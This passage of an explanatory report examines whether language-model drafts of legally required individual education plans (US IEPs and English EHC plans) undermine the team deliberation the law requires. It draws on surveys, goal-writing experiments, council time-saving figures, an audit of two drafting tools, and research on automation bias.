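# Automation bias and AI-drafted individual plans that the law requires people to deliberate

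## AI-drafted plans and the duty to deliberate

An individualized education program (IEP) is the legally binding plan that a team including the parents writes for a child in special education in the United States. Federal law requires one for each of more than eight million students, according to NPR's *Overworked and understaffed* (2026). England has a similar document, the education, health and care plan (EHC plan), and councils and care agencies elsewhere also write such plans for individuals. In the last few years, the people who write these plans have begun to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the first version. An AI draft is a plan, or part of one, that a program produces before the responsible people have decided its content.

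The law expects the people responsible for an individual plan to deliberate, which means weighing the facts of one person's case and the possible alternatives while the outcome is still open. It is disputed whether they still do so when they already have an AI draft that looks finished.

### One child's plan

A sample IEP from the State of Tennessee describes Jackson, a boy with a learning disability in reading. He has trouble decoding words of several syllables and many words with a soft "c" in the middle, which affects his reading fluency and his comprehension when he reads silently. He finds it hard to complete reading assignments of several pages with comprehension questions on his own. His parents, the Millers, told the school that he would like to take part in lessons without standing out from the other children, and the plan records their request for ideas on how to do this.

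Federal rules call a description of this kind the child's present levels of academic achievement and functional performance. *Individualized Education Programs*, in the government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), lists it first among the plan's required contents. Measurable annual goals come next, with how the school will measure progress and when it will report it. The plan must then set out the special education, related services, aids and program changes the child will receive, with a start date and the expected frequency, location and duration. It must address placement by explaining how far, if at all, the child will learn apart from nondisabled children. It must also cover accommodations on state and district tests and, from age 16 at the latest, life after school.

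These parts depend on one another, because what goes into the opening description of present levels shapes the goals and services. If Jackson's present levels cover only his decoding, a decoding goal and sessions with a specialist down the hall naturally follow. If they give equal weight to his wish not to stand out, somebody is likely to ask whether he could get the help in his ordinary classroom.

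The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) gives that choice to a team, so no teacher may make it alone. The team includes the child's parents, at least one special education teacher and, if the child is or may be in regular classes, at least one regular education teacher. It also includes a representative of the school district who knows the curriculum and the district's resources, and someone who can interpret what the evaluation results mean for teaching. One person may fill more than one of these roles. The parents and the district may each bring other people who know the child, and the child attends where appropriate.

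The eCFR's *Development, review, and revision of IEP* says the team "must consider" the child's strengths, the parents' concerns, the most recent evaluation, and the child's academic, developmental and functional needs. The team must also consider special factors, including behavior that gets in the way of learning, language needs, and whether the child needs assistive technology. It must review the plan at least once a year. The definition of an IEP requires the team to develop, review and revise it "in a meeting", although the parents and district may agree in writing to amend it between annual meetings without holding another.

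These provisions do not specify who drafts the document or when, so a teacher can arrive with a draft. Courts have had to decide when a draft becomes predetermination, which means that the district fixed the outcome before the parents took part.

### From a teacher's notes to the meeting

AI tools for drafting IEPs differ in the information they start from. Edutopia's *Staying Human While Using AI for IEPs* (2026) follows Casey Celeste, a special education teacher who types everything she knows about a student except the name into ChatGPT: reading level, recent assessment data, interests and frustrations. She then asks it to organize the notes, draft goals and suggest ways to measure progress. Other tools ask for less. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025), an *Education Week* article, describes a chatbot that a user built on New York State guidance.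 It asks for the student's disability category, behaviors and strengths, then follows up with further questions. A research system from Taiwan, presented in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), turns the transcript of a parent-teacher conversation into a series of graduated goals. Parents therefore contribute before the first draft exists, which is not the usual order.

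Commercial products can draft a full IEP as well as individual goals. A Georgetown University group that tests technology products for state attorneys general tried the demonstration versions of two, MagicSchool and Playground IEP. The group reports in Foo Law Lab's *Schools Using AI Large Language Models to Meet Special Needs of Students* (2025) that a teacher enters a narrative description of the student and gets a full IEP back almost within seconds. A language model produces this text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next, based on the prompt and patterns learned in training. If the teacher's notes leave something out, the model fills the gap with whatever usually appears in plans for similar children.

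Teachers then edit what the chatbot writes. The drafts Celeste gets back tend to be "professional and perfectly worded", and Danielle Waterfield, a University of Virginia researcher who once coached her, wants teachers to go back and forth with the chatbot until the goals fit the child. Mary Acebu, a California teacher who has built chatbots loaded with state standards and assessments for her school, described to NPR checking the whole output, a human touch she called "the final step". Both are careful users, but in Acebu's account the checking begins after the goals have been written.

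State guidance differs on how much of this is acceptable. Georgia tells educators not to use AI for "high stakes" purposes such as IEPs, as Blad notes. The Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Ohio's AI in Education Strategy* permits using AI for initial drafts, goals and ideas for accommodations, provided that the team makes the final decisions. It also lists using AI to merge several team members' statements of present levels into one. Although this looks clerical, a smooth summary may hide a disagreement, for example if Jackson's classroom teacher thinks he copes well in a group and his reading specialist thinks he does not.

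Parents are often the last to see the plan's text. Federal rules require a school's notice of the meeting to give its purpose, time, place and attendees, but not to include a draft. So the Millers might first read the draft at the meeting, after the model has written it and a teacher has approved the wording. They might not know that a model wrote it. Ariana Aboulafia, who leads work on disability at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, recommends in GovTech's *AI Gains Ground in Special Ed, Raising Legal and Ethical Concerns* that schools tell families in writing about any use of AI, ideally before the meeting. Ohio also asks schools in its guidance to inform families.

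### How many teachers draft with AI

The most quoted figures come from a CDT survey. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025), in *Hand in Hand*, found that 57% of licensed special education teachers used AI to help with IEPs or Section 504 plans in the 2024-25 school year, up from 39% a year earlier. (A Section 504 plan sets out accommodations for a student's disability under the Rehabilitation Act of 1973.) Teachers used AI for a wide range of tasks related to these plans.

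| Use of AI for IEPs or Section 504 plans, 2024-25 | Share of special education teachers |
|---|---|
| Any use | 57% |
| Finding trends in a student's progress to help set goals | 31% |
| Summarizing a plan | 30% |
| Choosing specific accommodations | 28% |
| Writing only the narrative portion | 21% |
| Writing a whole plan | 15% |

The overall figure combines very different uses. A teacher who asks a chatbot to summarize an existing plan isn't delegating any decision about the child. But more than a quarter asked which accommodations to include, which the law requires the team to decide.

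The share who had AI write a whole plan nearly doubled, from 8% to 15%. That 15% is about 41 of the 275 special education teachers in the sample. Aboulafia worries most about this group, which NPR describes as relying entirely on AI. But the survey item covered only whether AI wrote a plan in full, and a teacher can have a chatbot write every section and then rewrite half of it. The published figures do not include how much of the AI's draft these teachers changed.

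Some of the rise may come from a change in the questionnaire, which Laird and colleagues point out themselves. The 2024 survey asked about "ChatGPT or another generative AI platform", while the 2025 survey asked more loosely about AI that helps teachers develop or inform plans. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap, since simple random samples of this size (378 teachers in the earlier year) would have margins of error of five or six points each. The 2025 survey covered teachers of grades 6 to 12, not elementary schools, according to K-12 Dive. James Basham, a special education professor at the University of Kansas, suspects that real use is even higher, according to Disability Scoop's *Concerns Raised As Teachers Increasingly Use AI To Write IEPs*. In May 2026 NPR was still using the 57% figure, which was by then a year old.

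### Automation bias and anchoring

Nearly all teachers who draft this way say they check the result, but research on automation bias gives a reason to ask how well they check. Automation bias means relying on a machine's output instead of checking and thinking for oneself. It covers two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that look for software flaws, defines in passing. People make a commission error when they follow output that is wrong. They make an omission error when they miss something because the output did not include it.

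Both errors can occur in an IEP. When the Foo Law Lab testers described students with autism to MagicSchool, it added sensory problems and difficulty with transitions that the testers had not entered. A teacher who leaves the sensory problems in the plan of a child who has none makes a commission error, and the child may get services for them. For an omission error, suppose that Jackson's draft contains sound reading goals but does not mention assistive technology. The team must consider whether he needs any, such as software that reads long texts aloud. If the team never discusses it because the draft did not mention it, the team has made an omission error, and even a careful reader could not catch it by checking the draft for false statements.

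Anchoring, a different effect, is the pull of a first value or proposal on a later judgment, even when people adjust away from it. It can occur even when the machine has made no mistake. Most of the IEPs in the Georgetown test set the mark for success at 80%, meaning that the student must show the skill correctly four times out of five. That mark isn't wrong in itself, but a team that starts there may discuss the number and change it to 75% or 85%, when the same people might have settled on 60% for one skill and 95% for another if they had first looked at how Jackson reads now.

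The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international group of experts, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. Studies of older automation, in aviation and in monitoring tasks, had already found both kinds of error, and evidence has since accumulated for AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. In one randomized experiment, 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with suggestions labeled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably.

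Planning a child's year is very different from labeling data. A special education teacher knows the child, answers to the parents, and works with colleagues who may notice what she misses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability. The finding about effort applies more readily to her work. Accepting a goal takes almost no time, but replacing it means going back to the assessment data and writing a new one, often in the evening with other plans waiting.

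### A good plan and a deliberated plan

In arguments about AI and IEPs, people tend to conflate whether the finished plan is good with whether people deliberated over it. A good plan is accurate, measurable, lawful in form, and individualized, meaning that its content fits this child's needs and not merely those of a category. The federal rules address the two questions separately, with one section listing what the document must include and another listing what the team must consider.

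A team can approve a good plan without deliberating enough. Suppose a chatbot, working from good notes, drafts the same plan that Jackson's team would have reached after an hour of discussion, and the team signs it after five minutes. Nobody has asked the Millers whether sessions outside the classroom would make their son feel singled out, and if the goals fail by spring, nobody at the meeting will be able to say what the alternatives were. A team can also argue long and conscientiously and still write a vague goal.

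They also call for different evidence. Raters can score a document, as they do in most research on AI and IEPs. In Waterfield's study, for example, experienced teachers wrote goals from a student's profile and then drafted goals with ChatGPT from the same profile, and the ratings of the two sets did not differ significantly. This is evidence about the quality of goals but not about deliberation, because the study involved no parents, team or meeting. Studying deliberation requires watching meetings, comparing drafts with final plans, or asking team members what they considered. Quality also cannot be wholly separated from process, since a rater who sees only the profile cannot notice that a fact the parents would have supplied is missing.

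Part of the difficulty is that writing a plan involves both clerical work and thinking. Acebu used to spend about 45 minutes writing three or four goals, and some of that time went to searching a binder for the matching state standard. The search is clerical, but deciding what a child should be able to do in a year requires deliberation. A chatbot that drafts the goal does both.

Waterfield and Basham stress that teachers who are relieved of paperwork by AI have more time for the child and for fitting the plan to the child. Aboulafia and the Foo Law Lab lend support to the opposing view, that a text assembled from patterns is hard to reconcile with a duty to individualize and settles much of the plan before the team has met. Others doubt that teams deliberated much before AI, since teachers have long filled IEPs with ready-written goals from drop-down menus. Perry Zirkel, a scholar of special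 education law at Lehigh University, sees many of the same advantages and drawbacks in AI as in that older software.

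## The case that drafting by AI frees time for deliberation

Most people who defend AI drafts agree that a team has to think hard about each child, but they say that writing the document leaves too little time for it. Andrea Harkins-Brown, who directs a disability policy program at Johns Hopkins University, says in Government Technology's *AI for IEPs* that a finished IEP can run to 50 pages. She separates procedural compliance, the "nuts and bolts" of the document, from substantive compliance, which means making sure the document reflects what the child needs. If AI handles the nuts and bolts, she argues, team members "hypothetically" have more time to consider the child's needs.

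A special education teacher makes the same case more bluntly in *Using AI to Transform IEP Writing* (2026), an article in the magazine *Closing The Gap*. The teacher had been counting the days to retirement before trying AI. The teacher writes that the spirit of special education lies in individual support and partnership with families, "neither of which requires teachers to manually type nearly repetitive paragraphs," and argues that teachers with more time and energy can make plans more individual by adding their own examples and observations. The teacher also tells colleagues to ask AI for one section at a time, never a whole IEP, and to read every line before submitting it.

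Special education teachers are short of time. Elizabeth Bettini, who studies their working conditions at Boston University, told Blad that they work about ten hours a week outside the school day, largely on paperwork and case management, and that many schools set aside no time for writing IEPs. In *Using AI to Support Special Education Teacher Workload*, Goldman, Taylor and colleagues write that teachers in separate classrooms for children with disabilities report spending almost half their time on tasks other than teaching. About 70% of American public schools had vacancies for special education teachers in 2023-24, and unfilled posts leave other teachers with more plans to write. One mother told Government Technology that her son's plan contained another boy's name several times because a teacher with more than 35 plans to write had copied and pasted.

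In the CDT survey, 64% of the 336 parents whose child had an IEP or Section 504 plan said it was a good idea for teachers to use AI to develop or inform these plans.

Supporters differ on how schools should use the saved time. In a letter to *Education Week*, Fleming-Kendall (2026), an advocate and former school administrator in Ohio, lists instruction, planning, problem-solving and work with families. Planning and work with families come close to what the law means by deliberation. More often, supporters promise extra teaching. Olivia Coleman, who researches AI and IEPs at the University of Central Florida, told NPR that students with disabilities often do better when they have more face time with a teacher. An extra hour of reading practice might well help Jackson more than an hour of adults discussing him. That practice isn't deliberation over his plan, although a teacher who sees more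 of him has more to tell the team.

The argument therefore depends on whether the drafts are good enough to build on, and whether staff put at least some of the saved time into the child's plan. Researchers have mainly studied the quality of the drafts.

### Experiments on goal writing

In *Chatting With GPT* (2024), Rakap randomly assigned 22 novice special education teachers to write goals for five children with autism, either with or without ChatGPT. Rakap assessed the goals with the Revised IEP/IFSP Goals and Objectives Rating Instrument (R-GORI), a checklist of features that a well-written goal should have, such as a measurable result and a skill that is useful in more than one setting. The ChatGPT group's goals were significantly better, whether or not the teachers had earlier training in writing goals, and covered the children's strengths and needs more fully. The group also finished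 significantly faster. This comparison with a control group is better evidence of a time saving than a teacher's own estimate, but it covers only goal writing, which is one part of an IEP.

Rakap and Balikci again used random assignment in *Enhancing IEP Goal Development for Preschoolers with Autism* (2024; in print 2026), a study of 30 teachers of preschool children with autism. Both groups of 15 received written guidelines on SMART goals (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound), and the ChatGPT group also received a handout on using the chatbot. On a scale from zero to 10, the teachers with ChatGPT scored between 9.1 and 10, and those without it between 5.5 and 9.2. Because only one group had the handout, the study cannot separate the effect of the handout from that of ChatGPT.

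The two groups also chose different kinds of goals. Teachers with ChatGPT wrote a higher proportion of goals on communication, social skills, movement and the senses, and self-care, while teachers without it wrote proportionally more on behavior and on skills that prepare children for academic work. Rakap and Balikci reported these differences as simple counts, and in groups of 15 some of the gap could be chance. But if the chatbot did cause the gap, it influenced which goals the teachers chose. Harkins-Brown would count this as a benefit, because she thinks AI tools can suggest goals and teaching approaches that a teacher would not have considered. It would also weaken the claim that drafting is mere paperwork, because the team should decide whether a four-year-old spends the year on self-care or on early counting.

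Waterfield's 2025 study of experienced teachers, by contrast, found no significant difference in quality between goals written with and without ChatGPT. The student's profile covered disability, past performance and areas of need. The ratings covered six dimensions, including clarity, measurability and timeliness. Most of the teachers thought the chatbot's goals were at least as good as a special education teacher's. According to Edutopia, Waterfield and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT can lighten teachers' workload without making the goals worse. That conclusion goes slightly further than the result, since a study that is too small can miss a real difference.

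Novices may gain more than experienced teachers because they have more to learn about writing goals. Edutopia cites a 2024 study in which over half of special educators had not felt ready to write an IEP on their own when they finished their training. A draft can give them the format that their courses did not teach. The experiments used versions of ChatGPT from 2024 or earlier, and language models have improved greatly since then, so current tools probably write goals at least as well.

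This evidence supports the claim that a chatbot can produce well-formed goals quickly, but the raters scored only the written goals, and a well-written goal can still be wrong for the child. Suppose ChatGPT proposes that Jackson will decode three-syllable words with 80% accuracy by May. A rater can check the wording and the deadline, but only people who know Jackson can judge whether decoding should take priority over helping him finish longer reading assignments, and whether he would accept being taken out of class to practice.

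The order of tasks in Waterfield's study also limits what it can show about thinking. The teachers wrote their own goals before opening ChatGPT, so they had already studied the profile and could compare the chatbot's goals with their own. A teacher who uses AI to save time usually doesn't write goals first, and the study cannot show how well such a teacher would judge the same draft.

The samples are also narrow. Both randomized studies concerned children with autism. Harkins-Brown planned to repeat the preschool study with teachers of elementary students with learning disabilities, whose situation is closer to Jackson's. *Enhancing IEP Design in Inclusive Primary Settings Through ChatGPT*, a Greek study of teachers of students with learning disabilities, also used the R-GORI, but it had only six teachers, some of whom worked without the chatbot.

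### Time savings in American schools

Outside experiments, most figures on how much time AI saves come from the people doing the work. Casey Celeste, the teacher who types her notes into ChatGPT, told Edutopia that a solid IEP could take four to six hours without AI and that AI has cut this by more than half. According to K-12 Dive, CDT cites research finding that teachers who use AI every week may save up to six weeks over a school year, but that figure covers all their uses of AI, not only IEPs.

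*How AI Tools Halved This District's IEP Prep Time* (Peetz Stephens, 2026), published in *Education Week*, reports that AI tools halved the time a district's staff spent preparing IEPs, a saving similar in size to Celeste's. A district's experience carries more weight than that of one enthusiastic teacher, but preparation includes rereading assessments and weighing possible goals as well as typing. If a teacher's preparation falls from four hours to two, the total doesn't show whether the lost hours were all formatting or included the half hour in which she used to consider whether last year's goals were the right ones.

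### Drafting tools in English councils

The clerical part of the work is easier to see in England, where a council caseworker writes an EHC plan largely by combining reports from a psychologist, a speech therapist and perhaps a physiotherapist with the views of the child and parents. Delyth Mathieson, an assistant director at Stoke-on-Trent City Council, told councillors that AI would let caseworkers concentrate on quality "rather than a cut-and-paste exercise", according to the BBC's *AI speeding up special educational needs reports*. Staff upload the reports, and the tool extracts the relevant information and arranges it in the plan's format. A caseworker who knows the child then checks each report for anything the AI has misunderstood.

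Stoke-on-Trent council finished only 43% of its plans within 20 weeks in 2023-24, and children can wait longer for support when a plan is late. By May 2025 it had cleared its backlog, and its provisional figure for April was 83%, though that covers a single month. The AI tool does not account for all of the improvement, because the council had also recruited more educational psychologists, changed how it handled applications and put more effort into early help.

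Somerset Council has a similar tool. Families there had asked for a quicker and more consistent process, and staff had asked for less paperwork. The council's *Education, Health and Care Plan Digital Assistant AI Tool*, a page for families last updated in May 2026, describes the tool's role as purely administrative. Council officers review, edit and approve every draft before a family sees it.

Agilisys, a technology company that sells a drafting tool to councils, has published the largest count of use. It reports that teams in 25 local authorities used its tool 6,939 times between September 2025 and July 2026. In one of them, North Somerset, caseworkers now use the tool for every plan they write, according to the company's case study, *North Somerset*.

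Most claims about time saved on EHC plans come from suppliers too. Agilisys has published figures in a leaflet (Agilisys, 2025) and on a later sales page, *EHCP Agent*. With two partners, it also produced the *Service Definition Document for EHCP Plus* (2025) for public-sector buyers. North Somerset Council gives its own figure in a contract award notice, *Generative AI for Back Office Processing* (2025). There is also an estimate from before chatbots. According to Hirschmann and de Coverley's *Artificial Intelligence in Education and EHC Plans*, the government paid Ealing, Staffordshire and Suffolk councils £99,000 in 2018 and 2019 to explore whether analytics and AI could help produce these plans.

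| Source of the figure | Type of source | Saving reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018-19 project, quoted by Hirschmann and de Coverley | Councils | About 25% of cost, time or both |
| *Service Definition Document for EHCP Plus* | Suppliers | Drafting cut from six hours to under one |
| Agilisys, leaflet | Supplier | 80% of time per plan; over 1,000 hours for over 500 children |
| North Somerset Council | Council | About two hours per assessment |
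| Agilisys, sales page | Supplier | 75% of drafting time; over 17,000 hours for over 7,000 children |

The suppliers' savings sound larger as percentages than as hours. Dividing the total hours saved by the number of children gives about two hours per child in the leaflet and about two and a half on the sales page. Both are close to North Somerset's two hours and well short of the five or more that a fall from six hours to under one would save. Two hours a plan seems the safer figure, though this is only a rough check because the totals are rounded.

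It is also the more reassuring figure for anyone who wants caseworkers to deliberate. To check a draft properly, a caseworker has to read the reports behind it, as Mathieson described. Reading half a dozen reports, some of them long, and correcting the draft is hard to do in less than an hour. The sales page advertises drafts with citations, which might make checking faster. But the reading still takes time, and a council that reports a very large saving may be counting some of that reading as time saved.

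### Where the saved hours go

None of these figures measures what people did with the time they saved on a plan. The claim that this time goes into deliberation, or even to the child and the family, rests on personal accounts and councils' hopes.

In personal accounts, some of the time AI saves goes to students and some to private life. Mary Acebu, the California teacher who built chatbots for her school, told NPR that she now has time to talk to her students and build relationships with them. One of them, King, could not read at the start of seventh grade and now reads confidently, which Acebu credits partly to the time AI has given her. She also used to arrive at 6:30 for an 8:00 start and often went home after dark. Now she arrives half an hour before her students and leaves just after the last bell, so by her account at least an hour each morning has gone back to her private life. Celeste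 says that without AI she "would not have weekends". An EdSurge (2025) story on a Gallup report about teachers and AI mentions both emailing parents and getting home earlier.

Teachers were doing much of this work unpaid, so nobody should blame them for keeping the time that AI saves. If a teacher writes IEPs on Sunday evenings, a faster tool frees time on Sunday evenings, when there are no students to teach or parents to meet. Some of the saving must fall within the school day, since teachers also report heavy paperwork then, but the published accounts do not separate it from time saved outside school hours.

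Supporters can reasonably reply that rest matters too. Paul Stone, who has taught special education at Acebu's school for 22 years, told NPR that this year's workload had put a huge strain on his mental health. Both teachers think AI could help them avoid burnout. If AI keeps Stone in his job, the students' teams keep someone who has known many such children and may know these ones well. A new hire, even a well-rested one, would bring much less to the meeting. Keeping experienced teachers may be the strongest form of the benefit, but it would take years to show, and a count of hours per plan would miss it.

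English councils name different uses for the time that AI drafting would free. In *Exploring AI to Enhance SEND Services in Stoke-on-Trent* (2025), Stoke-on-Trent City Council hopes that caseworkers will work more with families. (SEND stands for special educational needs and disabilities.) In *Improving Education, Health and Care Plan processes*, a factsheet written while its tool was still in development, Somerset Council expected staff to spend longer refining each plan. Refining a plan to fit the child could well involve deliberation, but it could also mean tidying the text.

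A council with a waiting list could also use the time saved to write the next plan. A caseworker quoted in the Agilisys leaflet used to need about a day to write a plan and can now write two or even three in that time. This helps the next child in the queue, whose family may value earlier support more than a longer discussion. But the caseworker cannot spend the same time talking to the first family. On its sales page, the company also claims savings of over £5 million across councils. If a council uses the time saved to cut its staffing bill, caseworkers will not have that time to spend with any family.

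AI note-taking in social work is a related case. Somerset Council tried Magic Notes, which turns recordings of meetings into case notes and reports, with 20 staff in and around children's social care. Practitioners reported saving around 11 hours a week, and support staff five. Staff submitted assessments and reports 65% faster. The council says that the tool lets staff focus on care, but these figures measure administrative work and speed, not time with families. Magic Notes also writes only after a social worker has met the family and listened to them, whereas an AI draft of an IEP may exist before the parents have said anything. Good results for note-taking would therefore be only weak evidence about drafting plans.

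The hours that AI saves may also have been more useful than supporters assume. Cristi Ford argues in THE Journal's *AI Can Save Educators Time. Here's What It Shouldn't Take Away* (2026) that slow work in education often has a second purpose. A teacher grading a student's essay also finds out what the student has misunderstood. Ford is not against AI, and reports that educators in a study by the nonprofit Digital Promise liked limited uses that left them in control, such as generating assessment questions they could edit. But she wants schools to ask whether the time saved leads to better feedback, support or learning.

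Assembling a plan can also reveal disagreements between the reports it draws on. A caseworker who copies recommendations from two reports into the same section may notice that the psychologist wants a child taught in a small group and the speech therapist wants one-to-one sessions. She then has to find out why. A tool that merges the recommendations into one fluent paragraph saves her the copying, but she may never learn that they differed. The *Closing The Gap* article comes close to conceding the point. After explaining that AI has compiled most of the data about the child, it tells the teacher, "You are the cherry on top." Compiling the data includes deciding which facts about the child belong in the plan, and that is a large part of the thinking.

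A teacher who spends all the time she saves on her students' plans can still deliberate only for herself. Jackson's team can talk for longer only if his parents, his classroom teacher and the district's representative are free at the same time. Coleman and Waterfield's research is based on the idea that AI can reduce teachers' mental load as well as their hours. That might help a teacher arrive at the meeting less tired and more willing to reopen a question, but it would not make the meeting longer.

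Schools can also free time without AI. Bettini told Blad that administrators should protect time in the school day for paperwork, train teachers to do it, and have office staff schedule meetings, contact parents and make copies. Ariana Aboulafia of CDT calls AI tools a "Band-Aid" for overworked teachers. Bettini's measures cost money, and a district that cannot fill its vacancies may find a chatbot far easier to get. But a school that buys a drafting tool must still decide how to use the time it saves, while a school that sets aside time for IEPs has already made that decision.

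## The case that an AI draft settles the plan in advance

Critics of AI drafting mostly accept that it saves time. They object that the draft settles too much of the plan before the team meets, so the people the law makes responsible end up approving decisions they should have made themselves.

According to this argument, much of the thinking about a child happens while somebody is writing the plan. If a complete, fluent draft already exists, the team discusses what is in it, and reviewers check its statements but seldom ask what is missing. They then sign, certifying thinking that nobody did. A team could avoid this at any of these steps, for example by agreeing on the child's main needs before anyone opens a chatbot. The argument is therefore about what usually happens, and evidence can count against it.

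### Thinking by writing

To write a reading goal for Jackson, a teacher has to choose a skill, say how well he does it now, decide how much better he should do it by next spring, and find a way to measure his progress. She may be unsure how well he does it now, go back to her records, and notice that he copes with long words when someone reads alongside him but not on his own. That might lead her to a different goal. If an AI drafts the goal for her, she has much less reason to go back to the records.

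A teacher also knows things she would never think to type into a prompt. Bascus, Ellison and colleagues make this point in a literature review in NASET's *Special Educator e-Journal* (2026), the magazine of a professional association for special education teachers. They write that a program has only the prompt, while teachers also draw on observation, conversations with the family and their relationship with the student, some of which is hard to put into words. A teacher who writes the goal herself can use that knowledge without having to describe it.

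Bateman makes much the same claim in the title of a blog post for the Council for Exceptional Children, *An Algorithm Can't Know a Child*. The post begins with the years before 1975, when American schools shut out many children with disabilities and put many others in programs that taught them little. The individual plan was part of Congress's remedy. But Bateman, a specialist in special education disputes, does not oppose AI drafting. According to the summary of a podcast interview, *AI and the IEP*, Bateman thinks AI should support professional judgment without replacing it, and can help teachers write more individualized plans.

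Bascus and colleagues also make the opposite argument in the NASET review. Waterfield's teachers wrote equally good goals with and without ChatGPT, and from this Bascus and colleagues infer that the chatbot leaves experienced teachers more capacity for harder decisions, such as interpreting assessments and weighing a student's preferences. But ratings of the goals cannot show whether teachers using the chatbot shifted their effort to better uses or simply made less effort.

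### The Georgetown audit

If the team mostly discusses what is in the draft, the source of the draft's content matters. The most detailed evidence on this is *From Chalkboards to Algorithms* (2025), a Georgetown audit of MagicSchool and Playground IEP. Smith, Obinna and colleagues generated 200 IEPs from 20 prompts, each about an invented student with a different disability. They kept the description of the disability and behavior the same and varied the student's gender, race, religion and grade. The Foo Law Lab published a summary of the audit in August 2025.

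| What the testers entered | What the tool produced |
|---|---|
| The same 10-year-old Jewish student with ADHD, several times (Playground IEP) | Once, a quiet space for prayer and holidays off without academic penalty; another time, no religious accommodations but a monthly religious discussion group |
| A seventh grader with autism, as a boy and as a girl (MagicSchool) | The boy had strengths in technology and science; the girl had strong interests in unnamed subjects |
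| A student with dyslexia, as a boy and as a girl (MagicSchool) | The boy would read aloud with 90% accuracy; the girl would plan and write paragraphs with graphic organizers |
| A single space, ten times (Playground IEP) | A plan anyway, in one case for an assumed fifth grader working on self-regulation |

The two dyslexia plans show how a draft can set the agenda. The boy's team would probably start with how accurately he should read aloud, and the girl's team with how she plans her writing. Either goal might suit a student with dyslexia, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would have no reason to object. But no person would have decided which goal each student should have.

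These pairs are weak evidence of gender bias, however. The testers never got the same text twice from the same prompt, so a difference between one boy's plan and one girl's may be due to chance. To distinguish bias from chance, they would have had to generate many plans for each and compare the difference between the groups with the variation within them. Playground IEP's goals for social science are more suggestive. A girl's plan emphasized women's contributions to history and a non-binary student's emphasized those of non-binary and LGBTQ+ people, while boys and students of unspecified gender got no such goals. That result also rests on few tests, and Smith and colleagues found no trend by race or religion in the same product.

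Randomness supports the critics' argument almost as much as bias does. If the program writes three different plans from one description, the description did not contain enough to determine the plan, and the program's randomness decided the rest. The Foo Law Lab writes, "Randomly producing different recommendations for identical student profiles is not 'individualized.'" Developers can reduce the randomness, according to the full report. This would make the tool more consistent, but two quite different children would be more likely to get the same plan if their teachers typed the same few lines.

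Other parts of the plans hardly varied. In the full report's account of MagicSchool, between 87% and 90% of the IEPs, depending on the type of disability, used 80% as the measure of success, although the prompts had not asked for it. Every Playground IEP had an annual goal, three quarterly benchmarks and three activities for each benchmark.

Smith and colleagues credit MagicSchool with accurately matching support to disabilities. Its plans for dyslexia covered reading and writing, for example, and those for physical disabilities covered mobility and adaptive equipment. But support that matches the disability may still be a poor fit for Jackson.

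A teacher would probably notice that Playground IEP had filled in information missing from the blank prompt, because this was stated in the output. It is more worrying that MagicSchool added sensory problems to the plans of students with autism. Many autistic children have such problems, so the addition looks plausible, and a classroom teacher who has known a child for three weeks might assume that a colleague had observed the problems.

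The audit's testers used the companies' public demonstrations, with short descriptions of invented students, and signed up to MagicSchool as any teacher could. A district's own version, given a real child's assessments, might produce better drafts. In the audit, no teacher edited the drafts and no team discussed them, so it is evidence about what reaches a team, but not about what the team does with it.

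### Review and signature

Reviewers need another source, such as the child's file or their own memory, to notice what a draft leaves out. Teams already miss things without AI. Cella-Perez, Placido and colleagues, who work in schools as teachers and behavior technicians, write in the same issue of NASET's magazine that assistive technology rarely comes up in the IEP meetings they attend, which focus on accommodations, behavioral support and minutes of service. An AI draft that omits assistive technology would not change this, but a draft with a paragraph on it might start a discussion that many teams now skip.

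The products do little to encourage review. MagicSchool's terms of service recommend an "80/20 rule" under which the AI does 80% of the work and the teacher refines the rest, but Smith and colleagues found no explanation for that split. The tool displayed its advice to check for bias and accuracy only the first time a teacher opened it. Playground IEP's terms make the user responsible for reviewing everything, but in the version the group tested, users could not correct one section by hand inside the tool and could only type another short prompt.

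In a 2026 paper, Naatz and Ruppar warn that professional judgment may take "a back seat", in the NASET review's words, when teachers rely too heavily on AI. Bascus and colleagues add that a teacher can easily "cognitively check out" when the output looks masterful. Both worries are reasonable, but Naatz and Ruppar's paper reports an exploratory survey of how often special education teachers use AI and why they adopt it. They did not observe teachers reviewing drafts, so the survey cannot show how often teachers defer to a draft instead of using their own judgment. Experiments in medicine and other fields address that more directly.

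A polished draft also removes a clue. When a teacher writes a plan in a hurry, a vague paragraph or a wrong name may alert a parent that nobody thought hard about it. Ruttenberg, a neuroscientist and autism advocate, similarly argues that parents should worry more if they cannot tell a chatbot's goals from a teacher's, in *A Teacher Used ChatGPT to Write Your Child's IEP Goals*, an October 2026 Substack post responding to Waterfield's study.

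Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, makes a more general version of the claim about signatures. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, so the policies lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, sees the same assumption that people can provide this oversight in current American policy, from the White House's national framework for AI to state bills that require human review.

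Ohio's guidance for schools permits AI drafts on condition that the team makes the final decisions. This condition protects the child if teams change drafts when they should, but if they rarely do, it reassures parents and officials while the plans stay as the program wrote them. How readily teams change drafts may depend on why the district bought the tool. King (2026) observes in *Short on Resources, Special Educators are using AI* that interest in AI for special education comes partly from a wish to lower labor costs. A district that buys the tool for that reason is unlikely to pay for long reviews.

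Green's critique may apply less to IEPs than to, say, a risk score an official reads about a stranger. The Millers know their son, sit on the team, and can challenge the plan in a formal hearing. But they are also the members least likely to have seen the draft before the meeting, and they may not know which parts were chosen by a person rather than the AI.

### The legal objection

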